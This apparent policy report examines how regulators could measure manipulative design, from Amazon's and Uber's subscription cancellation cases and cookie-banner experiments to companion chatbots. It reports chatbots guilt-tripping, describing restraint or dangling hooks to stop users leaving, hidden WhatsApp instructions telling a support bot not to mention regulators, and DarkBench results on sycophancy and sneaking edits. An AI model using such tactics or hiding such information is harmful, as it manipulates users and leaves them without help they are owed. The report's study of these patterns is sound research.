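| Did customers give informed consent? | Left for trial | Amazon must provide a clear button to decline Prime |
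| Was cancellation simple? | Left for trial | Amazon must provide an easy way to cancel, using the same method as sign-up |
| Should Amazon pay civil penalties? | Left for trial | $1 billion |

The settlement does not establish that Iliad broke the law, and another company's lawyers could still argue that a similar process is simple. Its design terms bind only Amazon, but they are fairly specific about one form of wording. During checkout, some customers could decline Prime only by clicking a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". The FTC says Amazon can no longer use a button like "No, I don't want Free Shipping". A click count would not have caught this design or other confirmshaming.

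The cancellation terms are closer to a general standard. The process cannot be "difficult, costly, or time-consuming", and members must be able to cancel the same way they joined. The FTC's summary includes no maximum number of pages or clicks.

### Uber's 12 to 32 actions

The FTC sued Uber in April 2025 over Uber One, a subscription that costs up to $9.99 a month and offers discounts on rides and deliveries. The FTC (2025) accused the company of making it difficult to leave despite promising that customers could "cancel anytime". The alleged numbers of steps are much higher than Amazon's. According to Levine's (2026) summary of the complaint in *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups*, cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. The DC Attorney General's office gives the minimum as 7 screens and 12 actions in *Attorney General Schwalb Joins Lawsuit Against Uber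 Over Deceptive Subscription Practices*.

The difference between the two figures matters because the cancellation process depended on the date. *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the allegations, which Judge Jon Tigar had to accept as true at that stage. A member had to go through several screens to find the "End membership" button, then answer a survey about why they were leaving. The button for continuing moved from screen to screen, so someone who tapped the same spot each time could miss it.

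Canceling was even harder in the last 48 hours before a payment was due. For much of the period, the "End membership" button disappeared during those hours. When it was visible, it led to a screen that advertised savings of $25 a month. Members who clicked "Close" to decline often landed back at the survey and had to start again, which customers described as an endless loop. Uber also told them to contact support, but for most of that time didn't explain how. Those who found the support chat could wait hours or a full day for an answer, while the next charge went through.

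These allegations show two more ways a count can go wrong. An inspector who tested the app mid-month could record about a dozen actions and never see the process that members faced just before renewal. And a loop has no fixed number of steps, so the inspector could report only how many times they went round it before giving up.

Uber denies wrongdoing. As Levine reports, a spokesperson said in April 2025 that cancelling "can now be done anytime in-app" and takes most customers 20 seconds or less. This may conflict with the count of 12 actions less than it seems to. At 2.65 seconds per click with thinking time, the estimate used earlier for Honda, 12 actions take about 32 seconds. Without thinking time they take about 16, and tapping a phone may be quicker than using a mouse. Uber may also have been describing a newer process than the one in the complaint, since the spokesperson said "now".

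In April 2026, Judge Tigar let most of the case go ahead. He dismissed a claim about Uber's advertising of "$0" delivery fees, and Bloomberg Law's *Uber Unable to Toss All of FTC's Subscription Cancellation Suit* (2026) reports that he also dismissed the state-law allegations but allowed them to be brought again. He did not rule separately on whether cancellation was "simple", but he did consider whether Uber had properly told customers how to cancel. Uber said that it had, because its sign-up screens told them to cancel "in the app". The judge thought this gave little guidance when the button was so hard to find. It was also inaccurate for the last 48 hours, when only a customer-service agent could cancel. He contrasted it with Amazon's instructions in another case, which named the exact account page to visit and which the court there found sufficient.

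Coniglio and Nicastro (2026), in *The FTC's Weak Case Against Uber One Could Cost Consumers*, agree with the dismissal of the delivery-fee claim and think the rest of the FTC's case is weak too. A magistrate judge said Uber had been in "nonstop violation" of a deadline for giving data to the FTC, according to Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*. The Amazon case suggests that such data could matter if it shows what people did after they tried to leave.

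A settlement conference is scheduled for 26 January 2027 and a trial for 20 September 2027. A customer also filed a proposed class action against Uber in October 2026. The FTC has not yet proved its counts in court.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC had tried to avoid arguments over what counts as "simple" with its click-to-cancel rule, which required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. The rule, announced in October 2024 after a 3–2 vote, covered subscriptions sold in any medium, including by telephone and in person, whereas ROSCA covers only online sales. It also banned misrepresentations and required sellers to disclose the important terms and get separate consent to the recurring charge.

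Under that rule, the FTC could have used Prime's sign-up process as its benchmark. Leaving took six clicks and joining took one or two, which would have been direct evidence of a violation. A court would still have needed to use some judgement, because a short process is not necessarily an easy one. A company could also have argued that joining was quick only because it already had the customer's card details.

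The rule never fully took effect. Industry groups challenged it within days, and on 8 July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck it down, six days before companies had to comply. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, the court did so because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of the rule's likely effects, which it must do first for any rule with an economic effect of more than $100 million. The ruling was entirely about procedure, and the court did not decide that the FTC lacked the power to make leaving as easy as joining, or that such a rule would be a bad one.

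The decision restored the 1973 rule, which covers only plans like book clubs, where the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer declines. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that the rule applied to only 25 sellers. ROSCA still applies to online subscriptions, and some states and cities have their own laws. New York City adopted click-to-cancel rules in July 2026, according to Bode's *click to cancel*.

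In March 2026 the FTC restarted the process with its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), which asked the public whether to bring back some or all of the 2024 requirements, keep the 1973 rule, or try an alternative such as educating consumers and businesses. The agency reported that complaints about these subscriptions had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Comments closed on 13 April. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the FTC may propose a rule or specific amendments, or do nothing further. The agency does not appear to have proposed either by early December 2026.

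The FTC seems interested in measures other than clicks. It asked how long customers take to enrol and to cancel, and wanted figures for slower and faster customers as well as the average. The time would be measured from when a customer reaches the website or calls the number, and would include any wait for a representative.

The FTC also asked about "saves", its term for discounts and other incentives that companies offer to people who are trying to cancel. It recognised that saves can benefit customers, some of whom will be glad to stay at a lower price, so it asked what share of people accept them, how much money those people save, and how much longer cancelling takes for everyone who declines. It also asked how often people try to cancel and fail to finish.

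## How much does friction change what people choose?

One extra click can change what people do. When researchers moved the "reject all" button on a cookie banner one click further away, most of the people who would have pressed it gave up. But to say that a design distorted a choice, a researcher also has to know what people would have chosen without it, which is much harder to establish than the number of clicks a design requires.

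### Mild and aggressive patterns

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered nearly 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection plan that participants believed would cost them money. A control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version showed accepting as the recommended choice and put the option to decline behind a button marked "Other options". In the aggressive version, people who tried to decline also had to go through screens about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question.

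In slides for California's privacy agency, Strahilevitz (2022) reported that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those who saw the mild version and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one. Counting people who abandoned the survey as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%, which implies that the aggressive version drove away about one person in eight. A real company would lose those customers, so it might do better with the mild version.

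Both versions mix friction with wording, so these results can't show how much the extra steps contributed. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested patterns separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. Of these three, obstruction is the only one that counting steps would reliably detect.

### Moving "reject all" one click away

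*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of adding one step to refusing consent. Forty people installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. Each person saw every design four times, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices across designs. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the website and 23 points for banners that didn't. In about 93% of interactions, people never went beyond the first page. The sample was small, young and well educated, recruited through a university mailing list and a personal network.

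*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a larger field experiment with 563 Americans, who visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. A browser extension showed one of six banner designs at random on each new site. Where it could, it also passed the person's choice on to the site, so that it had real consequences.

The most neutral banner showed all the options at once. During ordinary browsing, 61% of choices on this banner were to accept all cookies and 14% to reject them, while in 22% of cases people closed the banner without choosing. Hiding "reject all" behind the settings button cut rejections by 9.3 points, or about two-thirds. Those 9.3 points divide up as follows:

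- 6.0 points closed the banner
- 1.7 points accepted all cookies, a change small enough to be chance
- 1.6 points accepted some cookies

This matters more where closing a banner counts as acceptance. American websites usually treat it that way, so 7.7 of the 9.3 points would end in full tracking. Regulators in France and Luxembourg treat closing as refusal, so if people there behaved the same way, only 3.3 points would end in any consent.

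The close button may also help explain why Nouwens and colleagues found a much larger rise in acceptance. In their experiment, pop-ups that people ignored came back up to five times, so ignoring one was a poor way to get rid of it. Farronato and colleagues' participants could close a banner by clicking the X once.

In the larger experiment, people browsing normally spent an average of 7.34 seconds on the neutral banner. Going into the settings added about 4 seconds, compared with the 2.65 seconds the keystroke-level model gives for one click.

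### Steps, defaults, colours and words

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019), a third field experiment, tested defaults by varying the consent notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. According to Nouwens and colleagues' summary, acceptance was 0.16% when the boxes for different kinds of cookies started empty and 83.55% when they were already ticked. Part of this gap is due to friction, because anyone who wanted to accept everything had to tick each empty box.

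The table compares these effects. The figures from Farronato and colleagues are for ordinary browsing.

| Change to the banner | What it alters | Change in full acceptance, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" moved one click away | Steps | +22 to +23 | Nouwens and colleagues |
| The same change, in the larger experiment | Steps | +1.7, possibly chance (rejections fell by 9.3) | Farronato and colleagues |
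| "Accept all" moved one click away | Steps | −43.1 | Farronato and colleagues |
| Boxes ticked in advance | Default | +83.4 | Utz and colleagues |
| "Accept all" listed first | Order | +3.8 | Farronato and colleagues |
| "Accept all" highlighted in colour | Prominence | −0.7, possibly chance | Farronato and colleagues |
| List of companies added to the first page | Detail | −20.0 | Nouwens and colleagues |

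On this evidence, California has better grounds for comparing steps than for comparing button colours. The evidence on colour is mixed. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, lists highlighting as one of the strong influences Utz and colleagues found, but Farronato and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding little effect.

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) proposes software that calculates how much each button stands out, without testing which button people choose. An inspector could use this score much like a step count. But a large difference in prominence might produce only a very small difference in behaviour, and only an experiment can measure that effect.

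The biggest gap in the banner research is the effect of wording. Farronato and colleagues did not test persuasive language because they had too few participants to cover the many ways of phrasing a request. Their results are therefore a weak guide to chatbots, which influence people mostly through words.

A rule that counts only steps would therefore cover one of the strongest influences on how people answer a banner. It would miss the default, which can be stronger still, because leaving a pre-ticked box as it is takes no clicks. Friction can also add up when it is equal across options. Farronato and colleagues estimate that answering a neutral banner on every site costs about $4 per person per week, based on 7.34 seconds per banner, 53 new sites a week and time valued at $36 an hour.

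In an earlier version of their paper, Farronato and colleagues estimated that a single choice in the browser would be worth $4.60 a week to the average user compared with current American practice, while banning manipulative banner designs would be worth $0.60. The gap is narrower in a summary of the May 2026 version, which puts the benefit of browser controls at two and a half times that of a ban. Browser controls are worth more in both versions, but the dollar figures depend on how the researchers model people's preferences.

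### What would people have chosen otherwise?

Luguri and Strahilevitz assigned people to versions at random, so the 15-point gap between the control group's 11% and the mild pattern's 26% is a good estimate of how many extra people signed up because of the mild pattern. It doesn't show which people these were, since some of the 26% would have accepted anyway. The estimate is enough to justify banning a design, but not to decide which customers deserve a refund.

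A control group also has to see some design, just as Carolyn has to arrange the food in her cafeteria somehow. Acceptance varies widely even without deliberate nudges. It was 61% to 65% in Farronato and colleagues' field experiment, and they cite two laboratory studies from 2024 that found 77% and 83%. They put acceptance of Apple's app-tracking prompt, which discourages sharing, at about 44%.

Habit can make the effect of friction harder to measure. *Using Salient Object Detection* warns that years of unfair banners may have trained people to click "accept", and that participants may share data more freely because they trust the researchers to protect it. In the first of two online experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most participants agreed to every request whatever the design, so dark patterns had little room to raise acceptance. When the researchers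 reversed the nudges to favour privacy, obstruction and defaults did change people's choices.

One alternative is to ask people what they wanted. Nouwens and colleagues showed participants their own answers and asked whether these matched their ideal settings. They report that 25 people's choices did not match, but 11 of those people "somewhat" agreed that their choices matched, and only 11 disagreed at all. The most common explanation for a mismatch was the pop-ups' design.

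Farronato and colleagues studied what people think closing a cookie banner does. About 52% of participants thought it meant rejecting cookies, and 22% thought it meant accepting them. After accounting for these beliefs, the researchers estimate that people meant to refuse in about 30% of cases but clicked "reject all" in only 14% during ordinary browsing, so a regulator who looked only at clicks would miss about half of the intended refusals.

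These participants had volunteered to install software that recorded their browsing, so they may care less about privacy than most people. In a later version of the paper, Lin (2026) reports a follow-up survey in which separate American and European samples expressed similar attitudes, but this doesn't show that Europeans would respond to the designs in the same way.

Matthew Kugler, Lior Strahilevitz and two co-authors avoided the problem by assigning a preference to half their participants. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, they recruited more than 1,700 adults to try what looked like a new video streaming service. Signing up involved six privacy choices. Half the participants were told to protect their privacy as much as possible, so any choice they made that gave away data was a mistake. The other half chose as they normally would.

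Dark patterns led people in both halves to give up more data. The patterns included extra clicks, defaults that favoured sharing, less prominent information and repeated requests to reconsider. Visual tricks worked in this sign-up process but not on Farronato and colleagues' banners, perhaps because people signing up have more to read and overlook. The drawback of this method is that people may pursue an assigned goal less persistently than one of their own.

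### Subscriptions that nobody cancels

People can keep paying for a subscription without making a choice. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used records from a large payment-card network to study ten subscription services. When a bank replaces a card, for example because it has expired, the subscription stops unless the customer enters the new details. Cancellations were much higher in months when cards were replaced.

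The jump in cancellations when a card is replaced suggests that many subscribers had been paying for something they no longer valued. If people always cancelled as soon as they stopped wanting a service, a new card would make little difference. Einav and colleagues estimate that this inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. For example, if someone enjoys a $10-a-month service for ten months and takes another ten to cancel it, the seller receives $200 instead of $100. Their 2023 working paper puts the increase at anywhere from 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

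These estimates hold the number of initial subscribers fixed. If companies had to make leaving easier, more people might join, which would offset part of the lost revenue. The baseline isn't perfectly neutral either, because entering a new card number to renew takes effort, and some people who still wanted the service may have let it lapse. The FTC has evidence that many people who failed to cancel Amazon Prime then used none of its benefits. This evidence avoids the baseline problem but covers only people who had tried to leave.

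In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain points out that the remedy depends on why people don't cancel. If cancelling is a nuisance, a symmetry rule should help. If they have forgotten about the subscription, a one-click exit won't help, because they never look for it. They need a reminder, or a subscription that ends unless they renew it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Dark Patterns*, Amelia Fletcher and her co-authors would ban renewal by default and require customers to agree to each new term. They would also make it as easy to cancel as to sign up.

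### Who is affected, and does noticing help?

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. Farronato and colleagues' results support this less directly. Their statistical model sorts users into three types, and graduates are most likely to belong to the type that an extra click deters least. Einav and colleagues treat taking cash advances on a card as a sign of low financial sophistication, and they found more inattention among subscribers who had done so.

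In the streaming experiment, dark patterns worked on both men and women, and on people of all ages, incomes and levels of education. A rule that protected only vulnerable groups would therefore miss many of the people affected.

Trying to protect oneself helps only partly. University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* reports that participants given the privacy instruction did somewhat better than the others, but the patterns remained highly effective against them. The experiment tested motivation, not awareness, since nobody pointed out the patterns. Awareness would probably help most against deception. A reader who spots a double negative can reread the sentence, but one who notices that the "reject all" button is missing still has to open the settings. Someone who sees through a companion chatbot's plea to stay may also still feel guilty about leaving.

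Strahilevitz and other researchers are studying whether California's rules have made dark patterns less common. According to the law school, they found that the rules are working, but companies are exploiting gaps in them and developing new patterns that regulators did not anticipate.

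## What takes the place of a click in a conversation?

A website shows most visitors the same buttons, so an inspector can count the clicks it takes to refuse and expect the next visitor to need the same number. A chatbot writes each reply during the conversation, and the reply depends on the model's training, the company's instructions and the user's own messages, as Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) explain in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). They warn that anyone who repeats their test prompts may get different answers.

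Replies can also vary with the person. The CDT list includes a pattern in which a chatbot brings up a user's past loneliness to keep them talking. Two people who say they want to leave in the same words could therefore face different amounts of pressure, and an inspector couldn't learn how much one faced by reading the other's conversation. The pressure also doesn't have to add a screen, as the companion apps' pleas to stay show.

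### Saying goodbye to a companion

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched about 25,700 conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg" (got to go). Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with the wellness companion Flourish and with a companion from an earlier experiment. People were more likely to say goodbye after long conversations. Most conversations ended without a farewell, so a rule that starts counting at the goodbye would miss them.

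In the audit of six companion apps, the researchers used GPT-4o to play the user. After four pairs of messages, they sent a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the companion's next reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation so that earlier chats would not affect the result. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics, agreeing on nearly all of them and excluding those on which they disagreed.

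The tactics appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish and covers 1,000 goodbyes. Across all 1,200 goodbyes, the rate was 31%. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) quotes De Freitas calling the number "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

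An inspector would need many trials to estimate such a rate. Someone who said goodbye to Chai once had an 86.5% chance of getting a reply with no manipulative tactic. After ten goodbyes, the chance of having seen no tactic was still about 23% (0.865¹⁰), and after 20 it was about 5%. The rates may also reflect the particular characters tested as much as the companies, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many characters and the researchers picked popular ones at random.

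### Why people stayed

The paper's abstract mentions four preregistered experiments, in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance. The text describes three, which followed the audit.

In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. Leaving took the same two clicks in every group, one on "End Conversation" and one to confirm, so counting steps would have shown no difference between the groups.

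The table combines results from the audit and two of the experiments. The last column comes from the final experiment, in which people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app after reading such a reply.

| Tactic | What the companion does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds in the chat after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
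| None | Gives a neutral reply | – | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Demands an answer first | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes stopping the user, for example by grabbing their arm | 13% | 63 | 74 |
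| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was the hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People sent an average of 3.6 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. That is nearly 16 times as many, though the paper reports it as "14x more" because it counts only the increase. The ratio is large partly because people sent almost no messages after the neutral reply. The hook kept people chatting about 82 seconds longer and drew about three more messages.

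Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked, but enjoyment was not why people stayed. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent under every tactic but none of the extra time, which suggests that they sent a quick retort and left. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt explained nothing, even though several of the companion's messages seem designed to cause it. The researchers had expected this because people had known the companion only briefly, and guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same one for months.

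One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told everyone to say goodbye, whether or not they wanted to stop, so some people may have been happy to continue. They partly addressed this by reading 250 of the conversations in which participants had kept typing. In about 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, they replied politely, and some comforted the chatbot or offered to come back later.

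The second experiment tested the hook on 1,160 people after either five or 15 minutes of chat. It worked equally well in both cases, so a company does not need to build a long relationship with users for the tactic to work. The hook raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

### What it costs the company

In the final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company and read a single exchange in which the user said goodbye. Restraint and emotional neglect did the most damage to the company, making people more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressure to respond also made people more likely to say they would quit and warn others, but not more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued.

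The fear-of-missing-out hook had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although people did see it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also among the least risky for the company, which De Freitas and colleagues say makes it especially tempting. If people in real life react as they did to this imagined exchange, customer complaints will direct regulators to clingy companions rather than to the more effective tactic.

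The researchers do not establish how the tactics arise. Developers may have written them into the companion's instructions, or training that rewards long conversations may have produced them without anyone asking for them.

### The CDT's 37 patterns

Chatbots can pressure users at points other than the farewell. Joshi and colleagues reviewed existing lists of dark patterns, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and arrived at 37 patterns in five groups.

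| Group | Patterns | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation (9) | Default sharing; disguised data collection; "privacy Zuckering" (prompting people to share more than they intended); false promises of privacy; making personal information public; coercion; "safety blackmail" (asking for extra data when someone is under pressure); address book leeching; making deletion difficult | Meta AI promised to keep a tester's secret, although companies may let staff read chats |
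| Informationally misleading design (8) | Unrealistic product presentation; faked capabilities; misrepresentation; impersonation; hallucinations; selective framing; reduced friction; bad defaults | Replika advertised a companion that "truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement (4) | Auto-play; infinite scroll; variable rewards; gamification | ChatGPT ended a reply with a teaser about what it could reveal next |
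| False social and emotional connection (7) | Cuteness; playacting; sycophancy (excessive agreement); playing on emotions; confirmshaming; personalised emotional manipulation; targeting vulnerable users | A companion claims to have watched a film and discusses what it liked |
| Incentivised and coercive monetisation (9) | Pressured selling; fake social proof; a deliberately weak free version; teasers; bait and switch; sneaky purchases; disguised ads; obstructing price comparison; payment to avoid a loss | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could open |

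The list describes what chatbots could do and doesn't measure how often they do it. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and had not seen a chatbot demand payment to prevent a loss, such as the deletion of its memories of a user.

Some of these patterns still appear in on-screen buttons and text. When ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, the pop-up shows "Keep chatting" on a large black button, but the option to stop is plain text that reads "This was helpful". An inspector could judge that pop-up by the same standards as a cookie banner, because one option is more prominent and the other is confusingly worded.

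Other patterns are much harder to turn into a rule. Every answer leaves something out, so a rule against selective framing would need a standard for what a fair answer contains. Hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, can mislead a user without serving anyone's interests. A follow-up question about room dimensions collects data, but it also helps someone choose furniture. Joshi and colleagues accept that some of the patterns can be useful or welcome, but they would rule out a few altogether, including playing on emotions and sneaky purchases.

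### Relationship-based patterns

Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, propose a narrower category of designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Confirmshaming is an early example because it relies on guilt, a social feeling.

They describe seven types, drawn from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on Character.ai:

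- baiting the user into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- asking them to care for the chatbot
- validating them excessively
- gaslighting, or making them doubt their own judgement

One user noticed that arguments with a companion chatbot quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". Another user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, and the chatbot replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. General-purpose chatbots often follow a milder routine of praising the question, answering it and then offering to do more.

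This category explains why a plea can keep someone talking when they could simply close the app. People are used to answering when spoken to and making up after a quarrel. The category is less useful as a test, because an inspector would have to decide whether a reply serves the product or the user, and an offer of further help may serve both. The evidence is also only illustrative, since some participants chose which chats to share, and Hiniker and colleagues present the seven types as a starting set for others to expand.

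It would help to know whether people react differently to the same pattern on a page and in a chat. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed users about dark patterns in language models. Interviews can show how people experience these patterns, but measuring the difference would take an experiment in which one group saw a pattern, such as a guilt-laden refusal, on a button and another saw it in a chatbot's message. De Freitas and colleagues tested only chats, but the politeness they observed suggests that the pattern might have a stronger effect there, since few people feel obliged to respond to a button.

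### Four things to count

A standard for conversations can still borrow from the website rules. It could start at the point where the user states a wish, such as to cancel, and end when the company has carried it out. Four units would cover much of what the farewell study and the two lists describe:

- **Turns to completion** are the messages the user has to send, from the one that first states the wish to the last one needed to carry it out.
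- **Retention attempts** are chatbot messages that urge the user to stay, or give them a reason to, after they have said they want to leave.
- **Repeated requests** are questions or offers that the chatbot makes again after the user has answered or refused.
- **Information withheld** is anything the user asked for, or needs in order to finish, that the chatbot could have provided and did not.

The table applies these units to an invented conversation with a music service's chatbot. Each number shows what that line adds to the score.

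| Line | What happens | Turns | Retention attempts | Repeated requests | Information withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks to cancel | 1 | | | |
| 2 | The chatbot asks why | | | | |
| 3 | The customer says it costs too much and asks when the next payment is due | 1 | | | |
| 4 | The chatbot offers three months at half price and does not give the date | | 1 | | 1 |
| 5 | The customer declines and asks again to cancel | 1 | | | |
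| 6 | The chatbot says it will miss choosing their Monday playlist, and repeats the offer | | 1 | 1 | |
| 7 | The customer declines again | 1 | | | |
| 8 | The chatbot says that access will end today and asks for a "yes" to confirm | | | | |
| 9 | The customer says yes | 1 | | | |
| 10 | The chatbot confirms that the subscription has ended | | | | |
| | **Total** | **5** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

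If the chatbot had gone straight from line 1 to line 8, cancelling would have taken two turns and the other scores would have been zero. If joining through the same chat also takes two turns, the company has made leaving three turns longer than joining. The confirmation in line 8 adds a turn, but it is protective friction, because a chatbot can misread a message and cancel something by mistake.

Line 2 is harder to score. Asking why someone is leaving does not urge them to stay, so it scores nothing by itself, but the customer may think they have to answer. An inspector could test whether an answer is required by ignoring the question and seeing if the chatbot still cancels.

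De Freitas and colleagues' coders agreed closely, which suggests that people can identify retention attempts consistently. However, those coders had helped devise the categories, so regulators would need to know whether outsiders agree as often. The audit also recorded only one reply to each goodbye, so it cannot show how many attempts a companion makes before it stops. Automated benchmarks can run longer conversations and use software to score them.

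A company could lower its score without reducing the pressure. Line 6 contains both a plea and an offer but counts as one retention attempt, so a chatbot could pack all its appeals into one long message, much as a website can merge several pages into one form. Inspectors could also count each appeal. The number of turns also depends on the user, since a polite person may send messages that the process doesn't require. Inspectors could avoid this by sending the same scripted messages to every chatbot. They would also have to time the conversation, because a chat could have very few turns and still involve a long wait, like the support chat that Uber's customers allegedly waited a day to use.

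The units give every retention attempt the same weight, although the experiments show that some work much better than others. Compared with a neutral reply, the fear-of-missing-out hook kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds and the emotional-neglect message for an extra 26. The hook would count as withheld information as well as a retention attempt if the companion really had something to tell, but often it probably has nothing to tell.

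Conversation can also make it easier to leave a service. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) considers how chatbots might reduce dark patterns as well as add to them. If a chatbot had cancelled Prime after one request and one confirmation, members would not have had to find the right button and get through the three pages that followed it.

### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

Withheld information is the hardest of the four units to count, because a transcript shows only what the chatbot wrote. On 19 October 2026, WIRED reported that some of WhatsApp's help pages had contained hidden instructions for its support chatbot. Dan Saltman had found them on 8 October. His company, Redact, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for deleting social media posts. KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) notes that the text appears in an archived copy of one page from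 9 October but not in a copy from 18 October.

Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports reading 545 help pages and finding 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Most were harmless. One, on the page about deleting an account, covered people who could not delete their account themselves because they had lost their phone or number. It instructed the chatbot to explain that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. It also said, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

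Another block applied when a user mentioned lawyers or legal action. The chatbot was supposed to leave legal matters to a qualified professional and not discuss privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user brought them up.

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the help pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. Saltman quotes a spokesperson from WIRED's report, who said the company wanted its chatbots to give good advice about using WhatsApp and not to give legal advice.

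That is a reasonable explanation for the second block, since a chatbot that gets the law wrong could do real harm. It is less convincing for the first, because telling someone that a regulator accepts complaints is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own European privacy policy tells users the same thing. The instructions show what the company wanted the chatbot to leave out, though they don't prove that it followed them in any particular conversation.

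Suppose a user who has lost their phone asks how to delete their account, and the chatbot follows the first block. It explains the waiting periods politely and accurately in one message. It doesn't plead with the user to stay or ask for anything twice, so an inspector would find nothing to count in the transcript. To notice the omission, the inspector would need a list of what a complete answer should contain, or access to the company's instructions.

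## What do tests of manipulative chatbots measure?

Reading a chatbot's replies one by one is slow, and a single chat is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. Researchers therefore build benchmarks, in which they send a fixed set of prompts to many models and use software to score the replies. The resulting percentage depends heavily on who wrote the prompts and which software scored the replies, though it can look as objective as a click count.

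### Six patterns and 660 prompts

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, one of the first benchmarks for dark patterns in language models. They defined six patterns, wrote prompts by hand to provoke each one, and had language models write more in the same style. After reviewing these and rewording some, they had 660 prompts. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models and collected 9,240 replies. Three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged every reply, including their own.

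The table gives the share of replies in which two of the judges, and an estimate of what human checkers, found each pattern.

| Pattern | What the chatbot does | Example of a prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User retention | Tries to create a sense of friendship | A lonely user asks for company after a bad day | 77% | 49% | 67% |
| Brand bias | Favours its maker's products | A user asks which chatbot is best | 29% | 15% | 14% |
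| Sycophancy | Bends the truth to agree with the user | A user suggests that the Earth is flat | 13% | 4% | 9% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person | A user asks if it is an empathetic person | 35% | 18% | 27% |
| Harmful generation | Produces dangerous content | A user wants an essay in praise of starvation diets | 55% | 56% | 48% |
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while editing it | A user wants the grammar corrected in an attack on the news media | 79% | 49% | 52% |
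| **Average** | | | **48%** | **32%** | **36%** |

The paper's headline rate is 48%, which matches the verdicts of GPT-4o, the harshest judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts give 43%.

### How reliable are the judges?

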